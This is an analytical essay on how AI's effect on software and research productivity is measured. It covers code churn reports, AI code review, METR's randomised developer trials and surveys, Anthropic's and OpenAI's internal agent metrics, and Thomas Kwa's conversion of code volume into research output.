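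The increase is also oddly large. An 861% rise means that churn reached 9.6 times its earlier level. With that increase, any team that used to delete more than about 10 lines per 100 added would now be deleting more code than it adds. That can't be typical of teams whose output is growing, so teams that started from almost no deletions or made a few enormous ones probably raised the average a lot.

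A similar problem affects the report's figures on incidents, which are failures in software that customers are using. Faros reports that incidents per pull request rose by 243%, monthly incidents by 58%, and merged pull requests per developer by 16%. For a team of constant size, the last two figures imply that incidents per pull request rose by about 36%. Percentage changes averaged across different teams don't have to agree with one another, but the gap makes the 243% figure weak evidence.

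The way the data was selected adds to the uncertainty. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters with the lowest AI use to the two with the highest. AI use mostly grew over time, so this largely compares earlier quarters with later ones, and other changes in between, such as layoffs or a new product, could also have affected the results. The report also leaves out measures without a statistically significant correlation with AI use, which makes the overall picture more dramatic than the full data would be. The companies are all customers of a measurement firm and may not be typical.

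GitClear, another vendor, published a widely cited report in 2025 on 211 million changed lines of code. Its title, as Denisov-Blanch and colleagues list it, refers to fourfold growth in duplicated code ("code clones"). The data end in 2024, before most developers had agents, and a multi-year trend can't isolate the effect of AI. The Cursor study found only a 7% rise in duplication relative to its comparison group, and that rise could be due to chance.

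Faros and GitClear may still be right that rework is growing. Their figures are a reason for a company to check its own code history, which shows whether the deleted lines were three weeks or ten years old.

### Automated review

Having AI review pull requests as well as write them could save human attention, but the early results were poor. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. Some of that difference must be selection, because people tend not to review changes they have no interest in merging. But the AI's comments were also often useless. In 60% of the 98 AI-reviewed, unmerged pull requests the researchers examined, no more than three comments in ten were worth acting on.

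Newer reviewers appear to be much better. Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase before it is merged. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a retrospective test of this reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. Reviewing every change would have caught about a third of those bugs before they reached users. Skilled engineers had already missed them, so the reviewer would have improved on the checks in place at the time. Incidents are also a far better test than comments or merges, because they are failures that customers experienced.

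Anthropic gives little detail about the method, and it sells the model in question. The most important missing figure is the number of false alarms. A reviewer that flagged every change would catch every bug, but engineers would soon learn to ignore it. A retrospective test also assumes that someone would have read and acted on the warning, which is less certain when each engineer has dozens of changes to handle.

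Catching a third of serious bugs may not be enough if the amount of code keeps growing. Suppose a company merges three times as many changes as before, as the one with the mandate did, and each change is still as likely to contain a serious fault. If a reviewer stops a third of those faults, twice as many as before will still reach customers. To keep the number level, the reviewer would have to stop two-thirds of them, or the agents would have to write better code.

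Xia and Miller object to automated review for a different reason. They argue that review is the last point at which a person decides what enters a codebase, and that a company that depends on merging at machine speed can't easily bring human reviewers back. Their data don't test this, but the company with the mandate is an early example. To return to its old rate of human review, it would need people to review about 65 more pull requests for every 100 it used to handle.

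## Timing developers with and without AI: the METR trials

Most of the estimates so far infer what developers would have done without AI by comparing different developers, or the same developers before and after they adopted a tool. METR has tried twice to estimate this more directly, by randomly deciding when developers could use AI and timing their work.

### Why researchers randomise

Developers who have a choice use AI on the jobs that suit it. If those jobs take less time, AI may have helped, or the jobs may have been easier. If a coin toss decides which jobs use AI, both groups contain roughly the same mix of easy and hard work. The average time for the jobs without AI then estimates how long the others would have taken without it. A count of commits or tokens doesn't show what would have happened without AI. With few jobs, one group may still be harder by luck, so small trials have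 wide margins of error.

Researchers running a randomised trial still have to choose what to measure, and the early trials mostly counted output. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) compare several early studies in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the paper on METR's first trial. Peng and colleagues timed developers writing a simple web server. Gambacorta and colleagues counted lines of code. Yeverechyahu and colleagues counted commits in open-source projects, though theirs was a natural experiment, not a randomised trial. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests in their company experiments with Copilot.

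| Study | What it measured | Result with AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | time to build one web server | 56% faster | the task is unlike most programming |
| Gambacorta and colleagues | lines of code | 55% more | AI may write longer code for the same job |
| Yeverechyahu and colleagues | commits | 37% more | developers may commit smaller changes |
| Cui and colleagues | pull requests | 26% more | developers may split work into smaller requests |

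The 26% is a gain in pull requests, though later papers describe it as a gain in completed tasks, output or productivity. If the requests stayed the same size and people worked the same hours, each request took about 21% less time (1 ÷ 1.26 = 0.79). If the requests shrank, people saved less time than that on the same amount of work.

The gains behind this average also varied by company and seniority. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites separate estimates by Cui and colleagues for two of the companies, in which weekly pull requests rose by 12.9 to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5 to 8.7% at Accenture. Junior developers gained most, while senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing, according to the summary in *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026). *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026)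 points out that these early trials covered tools that complete code or answer questions, not agents.

Researchers still have no agreed measure of productivity. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 markers in research on AI coding assistants, and a typical study used five. Studies that set out to measure productivity relied mainly on time and output.

### How METR fixed the tasks in advance

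In METR's trials, each developer listed real issues from their own project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue. Because the tasks were set before the toss and METR measured the hours taken to finish each one, inflating output by splitting the work into three pull requests, or writing 200 lines where 50 would do, could not improve the result.

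Those hours included time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for. The result was usually code that the project had reviewed and merged, which is a higher standard than passing tests.

METR measured the effect of AI as a percentage change:

*change in time = average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed − 1*

In the first trial, this simple comparison gave 34% more time with AI. But the tasks that drew AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the following equation:

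*log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)*

The AI variable equals 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI and 0 if not. β measures the effect of allowing AI after the forecast adjusts for the task's difficulty. A β of 0.174, for example, means that a task takes e^0.174, or about 1.19, times as long when AI is allowed. Because the model uses logarithms, equal percentage changes count equally, so an increase from ten minutes to twelve counts as much as one from five hours to six.

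### The early-2025 trial

Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The average task took two hours. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. When using AI, they worked mostly in Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now long out of date.

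Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. The 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists METR asked were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew fairly well which tasks would be long. But they were wrong about how AI would affect their speed.

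That mistake helps explain the slowdown. Developers didn't have to use AI on the tasks where METR allowed it, so anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the results and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted less than 44% of what Cursor generated, and lost the time they had spent reading and testing the rest.

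Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may be one reason it felt faster. After the trial, 69% of participants kept using Cursor. If it made the work easier, they may have had a good reason to keep using it even if the work took longer, and a measure of hours doesn't include that benefit.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: excessive optimism about AI, its unreliable output, the developers' familiarity with their code, the size and complexity of the projects, and the unwritten knowledge that the work required. One developer compared AI to a new contributor who doesn't know where in the code to make a change. The slowdown was greater on the kinds of tasks developers already knew well, which fits the weak results for senior developers in the autocomplete experiments. Some developers found AI very helpful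 on unfamiliar work. One who was new to a tool estimated that AI had saved three hours.

The slowdown persisted in several checks. It was 25% when work time was measured from screen recordings and 24% when it was taken from the developers' own reports on the same tasks. Among developers who finished every task they had committed to, the slowdown was 21%.

A more serious possibility is that developers did more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work, but this difference could be due to chance, and the code may just have been wordier. However, developers who said that AI had widened the scope of their tasks were slowed down less than the others. If extra work explained the delay, one would expect them to have been slowed down more.

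Inexperience is harder to rule out. The only developer initially thought to have more than 50 hours of practice in Cursor seemed to be faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had practiced for over 100 hours before the trial. Including that person moves the estimate for experienced users from about 25% faster to roughly no effect, but two people are too few to show whether practice helps.

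The finding applies to a narrow group, and the lower end of the interval is close to no effect. Becker and colleagues say it doesn't show that AI slows down most developers, and they expected better models to change the result even for this group. The gap between perceived and measured speed is larger and less likely to be due to the sample, since the experts made the same mistake. A developer's sense of having saved time is therefore weak evidence that they did.

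### The follow-up and its missing developers

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026 Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data gave an unreliable picture of AI's effect. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, including smaller and younger projects than before.

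| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimate for the returning developers changed from a slowdown to a speedup, but both of the later confidence intervals include zero, and six of the original sixteen developers are missing from the later data. METR (2026) thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

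METR first had trouble with recruitment because participants had to do about half their tasks without AI, and a growing number of developers refused. When METR invited the original participants back, one wrote, "I really like using AI!" Developers who expected the most from AI had the most reason to refuse, so the trial lacked those most likely to benefit from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing, but it believes that higher expectations of AI were the main reason they refused.

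Developers who did join chose which tasks to submit, and between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they had held some back because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another said that working without AI felt like "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

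Suppose, for example, that a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours without AI and 1.9 hours with it, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total for all ten from 38 hours to 19.1, or by about half. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the coin toss is still fair but covers only the other nine, and METR measures a saving of 5%.

More data went missing after the tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If developers abandoned tasks that were taking too long, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was, which would again understate AI's benefit. Missing tasks also undo part of the randomisation, because the two groups no longer contain the same mix of work.

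Agents made it difficult to time tasks. A developer might spend five minutes giving an agent instructions, work on something unrelated for 40 minutes while it ran, and then take ten minutes to check the result. The task took 15 minutes of the developer's attention but 55 minutes from start to finish. Developers told METR that such work was hard to report.

Much of the gain from AI may come from running several agents at once. In METR's analysis of Claude Code transcripts, the staff member with the largest estimated time savings averaged 2.3 main agents running at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. A trial that times tasks one by one could miss this gain altogether, though the extra tasks may have been less valuable.

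METR concludes from the missing developers and withheld tasks that its estimates are probably a lower bound. Only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected, which limits the bias. The conclusion depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up, which the first trial gives some reason to doubt. But a developer can be wrong about AI's average effect and still be right that it will save time on a task they expect it to cut from 20 hours to two.

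"Lower bound" describes the direction of the bias, but the estimate still has an ordinary margin of error. Chance alone could have made a true effect of zero look like a 4% saving. The trial makes it unlikely that a large slowdown was still typical of experienced open-source developers in late 2025, but it can't establish whether the usual saving was 5% or 50%.

### Newer trials

One way to keep developers in a trial is to let everyone use AI. METR did this in a pilot study that November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant had to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

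Nobody could hold back a task in this design, and extra code didn't improve the result, which was the script's running time. But the 1.8 is the gain from one model to a better one, so it isn't comparable with the 19% slowdown or the 18% saving, which are relative to working without AI. It also comes from a single task with a clear number to improve, and agents are well suited to trying many small changes and keeping the ones that help.

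On messier work, agents can still produce no gain. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two days on which engineers at a company tried an agent on robotics tasks. The agent didn't help them finish more tasks, finish sooner or produce solutions that worked better. It did worst on the tasks most like the researchers' earlier tests under cleaner conditions, where they had expected it to do best. The engineers' inexperience with agents was a major cause of the poor results. By the second day, the code they wrote with the agent had caught up somewhat in quality and readability, but mostly not in how well it worked. Two days may be too short to learn a new way of working, so this result is better evidence about the first weeks with an agent than about the long run.

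### Faster work and more valuable work

Even a trial with no missing data would measure only speed, but AI also changes what people produce. Some developers in METR's follow-up said that with agents they attempted different kinds of tasks that suited AI. Others said that the quality of their code, or the amount of documentation and testing, differed with and without AI.

Suppose a developer spends two hours on a task with or without AI, but with AI also writes a good set of tests. The measured effect is zero, although the project has gained the tests. If AI instead cuts the task to one hour but leaves code that the next person struggles to read, the measured saving of 50% overstates the benefit.

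*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) states the distinction mathematically. A person chooses how many of each kind of task to do, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, to maximize the value *u*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). Each task of kind *j* takes *t*ⱼ hours, and the total time can't exceed the hours available. A timing trial estimates how AI changes *t*ⱼ for the tasks that people submit, but it doesn't measure *u*.

Fixing the list before the coin toss doesn't fully solve this, because developers write the list knowing that they may be allowed to use AI. METR thinks the tasks in both trials probably fall between those people would choose without AI and those they would choose with it. Time saved tends to understate the gain in value on the first kind of task and overstate it on the second, so the direction of the error in the trials is unclear.

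### Asking workers about value

METR's survey in early 2026 tried to measure value by asking about it. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. METR defined value as what they, their team or their leadership would find valuable, and asked about it in three ways:

- how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's
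- how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI

The median answers to these questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, against three times for the separate question about speed.

The value answers vary enough to warrant caution. METR designed the months question and the fraction question to give matching results, so someone who needs two months to replace one month's work should say that they would have produced half the value. The answers didn't match well, so even people who take the distinction seriously find it hard to put a number on value.

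METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group it examined. METR tentatively favours the explanation that their answers were more accurate because they know about the first trial. They may also have overcorrected, do different work from the other groups, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helps most. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

The respondents' recollections of March 2025 are another reason for caution. The median respondent said that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable at that time. METR's first trial was then under way, and its developers also believed that AI was helping, but their measured times showed that it was slowing them down. The survey covers different people and many other kinds of work, so the 1.3 figure isn't necessarily wrong, but it is about what one would expect if the respondents were making the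 same mistake.

Developers in the first trial thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI (1 ÷ 0.80) but were actually working 0.84 times as fast (1 ÷ 1.19), so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overstated value by the same factor, a reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times would be about 0.9 to 1.3 times. However, there is no particular reason to expect the same factor with newer tools and a different question. METR knows of no other study that has compared reported and measured gains for the same people on the same measure, so this correction is based on sixteen developers.

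METR also examined the seven people who answered ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The claims of two others didn't fit its impression of what agents could do, and two gave too little information to judge. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value.

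Respondents said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of a large gain, because it used a language model to estimate the salaries and some people offered more than they earned. Since most of the value of an employee's extra work goes to the employer, METR suggests asking employers instead. It also suggests actually taking AI away for a month from some of the people who answer.

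When companies track how much AI speeds up their own research, METR recommends that they ask managers or productivity researchers the questions about value, since these people may judge the gains more accurately than those using the tools.

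## Research agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies use their own agents to develop new models. Anthropic and OpenAI both published measurements of this work in 2026, partly because of concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. Research is harder to value than a software feature such as an invoice button. It produces a better model or a better decision about what to try next, which may take months to appear and may owe as much to computing power as to anyone's work.

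### Merged code and self-estimates at Anthropic

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had been level from 2021 to 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code, up from a few per cent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. The company also says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code. That removes one reason for padding, but agents can write needlessly long code without that incentive.

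In March, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it left out dashboards and other jobs that people do only because AI made them easy. By METR's ordering, an accurate answer to such a question would, if anything, understate the gain in value. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

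Anthropic also has Claude read the records of Claude Code sessions and judge whether the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. Because the judge and the agent come from the same family of models, the judge may miss the same flaws as the agent. The measure also depends on how carefully staff check the work, because an unnoticed flaw doesn't lead to a correction. If staff came to trust Claude and read less of its code, the success rate would rise even if the code stayed the same.

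None of these figures measures how well Claude chooses what to work on, which Anthropic says is where it still lags furthest behind people. To test a small part of this skill, the company found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, these results don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. They are more useful for comparing one model with the next.

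### The 800 fixes and the 97% result

An example from Anthropic illustrates how much the choice of measure matters. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000 in Anthropic's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them.

The four years and the 800 fixes are poor measures of value. Anthropic lists this among work that would not have happened without AI, so it didn't save four years of anyone's salary. The fall in errors is much closer to what customers care about, and it would be just as valuable if eight fixes had achieved it. Its value depends on how common the errors were, since a thousandfold cut matters a great deal if one request in a hundred used to fail but very little if only one in ten million did.

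The other example is an automated research project on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, for instance, a method that reached 70 would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents proposed its own hypotheses, tested them, shared the findings and closed 97%.

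The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. Two people working 40 hours each would cost $12,000 at the $150 an hour METR paid in its first trial, so the agents got a far better score for about one and a half times the cost. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Those are the models Anthropic would want to supervise, so the 97% overstates how much of the real problem the agents solved. The project may still have been worth the money as a source of ideas. Anthropic measured the API error result, by contrast, in the service its customers use, so the gain did not depend on a later transfer.

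### OpenAI's workdays, spending and success rates

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave figures for the company's whole research organisation, including managers and people who maintain infrastructure. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for less total time than the staff worked.

In a Fortune report, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) describes this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. The figure measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours repeating a failed approach adds a full workday to it. If a new model did the same jobs in half the time, the figure would fall.

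Spending rose even faster. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August, and one in ten used more than $7,000. By October, these figures were $2,400 and $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's November report. An estimate by Epoch AI's Emberson in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* agrees with this. OpenAI attributes the growth to more activity and other factors, including a shift to more expensive models and changes in how agents behave.

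These amounts use the prices that outside customers pay, so they overstate what OpenAI itself spends. But the computing isn't free to OpenAI, which could otherwise sell that capacity or use it for experiments. Token counts grew more than the amount of work anyone got done plausibly could have. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase for the company's legal staff was thirteenfold.

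OpenAI's success rates are more informative. Another AI system estimates how long each task would take a person and whether the agent completed it. The table shows the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as reported by EconoTimes.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

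The rates also vary widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in the TechRadar article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, treats the second figure as a 75% failure rate. This overstates failure, because the other 75% includes any tasks that agents finished after a person stepped in. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one such intervention.

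An agent with a low success rate can still save time if checking its work is quick. Suppose a researcher hands an agent 100 tasks that would each take three hours by hand, and spends half an hour explaining each one and checking the result. That takes 50 hours. At a success rate of 46%, the researcher avoids 138 hours of work and saves 88 hours overall. At 25%, the saving falls to 25 hours, and if explaining and checking took an hour per task, the researcher would lose 25 hours. The value of agents therefore depends on how easily people can recognise a bad result, which a success rate doesn't measure.

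The rise since March may also have causes other than better agents. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign. Success would rise even with the same model if researchers learned which jobs suit agents, but the figures would understate the improvement if they assigned more ambitious work within each time band. The September analysis also left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which could make agents look better or worse than they are.

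Agents perform far worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the task length that models can complete 80% of the time, and those based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work. Part of the difference probably comes from the standard for success, because OpenAI's figures exclude any task where a person had to help. Benchmark tasks also have clear instructions and automatic grading, while a researcher's request may depend on a conversation the agent never saw. METR's maintainer study had already found a sevenfold difference in task length just from replacing tests with human reviewers.

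### Which measures come nearest to research progress

OpenAI published its second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It divides the measures into inputs, process and outputs.

| Category | What OpenAI measures |
|---|---|
| Inputs | agent use, agent use relative to labour costs, where researchers direct their time |
| Process | research activity, researchers' own views on AI |
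| Outputs | lines of code changed, experiments, a capability score called "OpenAI ECI" |

The inputs are useful for tracking cost, but they can stay level while the research changes. In August, after finding preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required staff to use it only in more secure systems. Over the next week, researchers used 59% less computing for one kind of training for Astra-class models. They moved most of the freed computing to other models, where use rose by 17%. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%, so the total would hardly have shown the sharp cut in the most advanced work.

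OpenAI counts lines of code and experiments as outputs, but under the definitions used for the invoice button, both are closer to activity. OpenAI acknowledged in September that such counts are easy to gather but hard to interpret, because it is unclear how they relate to progress.

In the LessWrong post *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) interprets the November charts as showing that code per contributor rose about eightfold while experiments per researcher almost levelled off. One explanation is that much of the extra code does little for research. Another is that computing power limits the number of experiments, in which case better code might still improve the experiments. OpenAI had reported a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its computing power had also grown a great deal, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone.

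The capability score is the measure closest to the purpose of the research, which is to produce better models. It is named after the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen in a straight line, at 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. If agents greatly accelerated research, one might expect the line to bend upwards. But a capability score lags behind the research, because a model can't be measured until it is built. The score also reflects increases in computing and staff, and it has the same weaknesses as the benchmarks behind it.

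The rate at which agents complete tasks unaided is a less direct measure of the final goal, but it is easier to attribute to agents. OpenAI suggested in September that this measure could be more useful than counts of code, though harder to develop and validate. However, a completed task may not have been worth doing, as when an agent finishes every experiment a team requests on an idea that was never going to work.

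A less obvious measure is how often researchers ask colleagues for help. At OpenAI, daily posts fell in one of the main technical support channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because attendance had dropped. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Nobody had made this count a target, and every question an agent answers saves a colleague's time. The count covers only one obstacle to research, though, and researchers who stop asking colleagues may be getting worse answers from an agent.

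### Kwa's conversion of code into research output

If none of these measures captures research progress, one option is to calculate it from the code, as METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to do with Anthropic's eightfold figure. Kwa presents the assumptions and conclusion as personal opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

The calculation starts by dividing a researcher's work into coding and everything else, such as reading, planning, and discussing results. Its simplest version uses a formula that economists call a Cobb-Douglas production function:

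*research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)*

The number β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median answer from the people Kwa asked. If AI helps only with coding and the amount of code rises by a factor *M*, research output rises by *M*^β. Eight times the code therefore gives 8^0.5, or 2.83, times the research output. The same rule gives the 41% gain from doubling pull requests in METR's example of the engineer who writes documents and pull requests.

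Kwa acknowledges that the result depends heavily on β. It would be 8^0.25, or 1.68, if researchers used to spend a quarter of their time coding, and 4.76 if they used to spend three-quarters.

Kwa then considers the possibility that AI helps less with high-stakes code, such as the code for a large training run. In one version, researchers used to split their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code, and AI makes them 22.6 times as fast at the first and 2.8 times as fast at the second. The gain in research output is then 2.49. It ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the splits that Kwa finds plausible.

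The next discount accounts for code being wordier when developers use AI. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and Kwa estimates that they wrote 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it. The true factor could be anywhere from 1.22 to 2.57, and the models in that trial are now old. Dividing eight by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much code. Combined with the allowance for high-stakes code, this discount reduces the gain to between 1.84 and 2.08.

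All these figures are for a researcher's work. AI progress also depends on computing power, which agents don't increase. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher:

*overall speed-up = (speed-up in labour)^0.55 × (increase in computing)^0.45*

With computing held constant, 2.83^0.55 gives 1.77. Applying the same formula to the other estimates gives the last column of the table.

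| Assumption | Gain in a researcher's output | Gain in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| All code is alike | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| AI helps less with high-stakes code | 2.33 to 2.66 | 1.59 to 1.71 |
| AI also writes wordier code | 1.84 to 2.08 | 1.40 to 1.50 |

This helps reconcile the eightfold figure with Anthropic's statement in April that AI's effect was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. By Greenblatt's formula, overall progress would double only when a researcher's output reached about 3.5 times its earlier level. Kwa's central estimate for a researcher is about 2.5 times.

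### Objections to the conversion

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and eight times in the one after. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the older ones, so Kwa argues that most of the later growth must be real. But Kwa concedes that researchers working very fast may stop reading the code, which would let it grow longer.

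A more serious problem is code that does something new but barely useful. Examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and an entire statistical method redone for a single check. Kwa suggests a minimum value for such code. If a job would take 25 hours by hand but one hour with AI, and someone chooses it over an hour of core work by hand, the job must be worth at least as much as that hour. This is only a twenty-fifth of the value of 25 hours of core work, so much of the code could still be nearly worthless.

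The whole conversion, including this minimum, assumes that researchers divide their time to maximize research progress, so any extra code they write must be worth writing. Kwa calls this "somewhat dubious", since people may also write code with agents because it is fun or convenient. The developers in METR's first trial kept using AI on tasks where it was slowing them down. Anthropic's staff have much more practice, so they are less likely to make that mistake, but the formula wouldn't show it if they did.

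The estimate could also be too low. If AI made researchers 1.3 times as fast at everything besides coding, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. The employees' own median estimate was four, which suggests that AI does help them with other work.

OpenAI's November survey provides another rough check. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing, to keep the best coding agents, EconoTimes reports. By Greenblatt's formula, losing 40% of labour cuts progress by about 24%, so agents that exactly offset that loss speed progress up by a factor of 1.32. The same calculation for computing gives 1.17. Both are well below 1.77. But the question was hypothetical, and a team that lost the best agents might still have older ones. A smaller team also differs from a slower one, so this calculation is only a hint that agents may be less valuable than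 the amount of code suggests.

### How easily other work can replace code

The simple formula sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, at 1. Kwa also tried other values, and the answer hardly changed. For any σ from 0.5 to 2, eight times the code implies a gain between 2.75 and 2.91. When σ is lower, extra code is less useful, but researchers would write eight times as much only if AI had sped up coding more, which would free more hours for other work. These two effects nearly cancel, and by coincidence they cancel almost perfectly when the increase is about eightfold.

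Kwa also argues that σ must be at least 0.5. At 0.5, researchers would have to code 23 times as fast as before and spend 17% of their time coding. At 0.3, they would have to code about 114 times as fast and spend only 3.5% of their time coding, which Kwa finds implausible.

Demirer and colleagues, however, estimated σ at 0.25 from GitHub data. The two estimates measure different things, so they need not conflict. The GitHub estimate measures how far extra work from one step towards a release can replace human effort at the next, assuming people do no more at the later steps than before. Kwa's σ measures how far code can replace the rest of a researcher's job, and Kwa lets researchers move their time between the two.

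That last difference has a large effect. If σ is 0.25, coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and the researcher now produces eight times as much code but does no more of anything else, output rises by only 26%. In Kwa's model, the same σ and eightfold rise give a gain of about 2.5 times, because researchers move almost all their former coding hours to other work. A low σ therefore implies a small gain only if people can't use the time they save. If researchers spend that time reviewing agents' code or waiting for compute, Anthropic would be closer to the 26%.

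Kwa's lower limit on σ is also less firm than it looks, because Kwa counts every line of code as equal to an old one. If researchers produced 4.4 times as much real code instead of eight times as much, a σ of 0.25 would require them to code about 31 times as fast and spend 7% of their time coding. That is still extreme, but one Anthropic employee said in June that they had written no code themselves for about five months. Both estimates of σ come from models based on little data, and records of how Anthropic's researchers spend their time would help more than either.

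Time saved on coding may also just move the bottleneck to other work. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main limits on progress. If AI helps a researcher think of twenty ideas instead of five, but the team can still test only five, the extra ideas are of little use unless someone can tell which of the twenty are most promising.

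### METR's expenditure horizon

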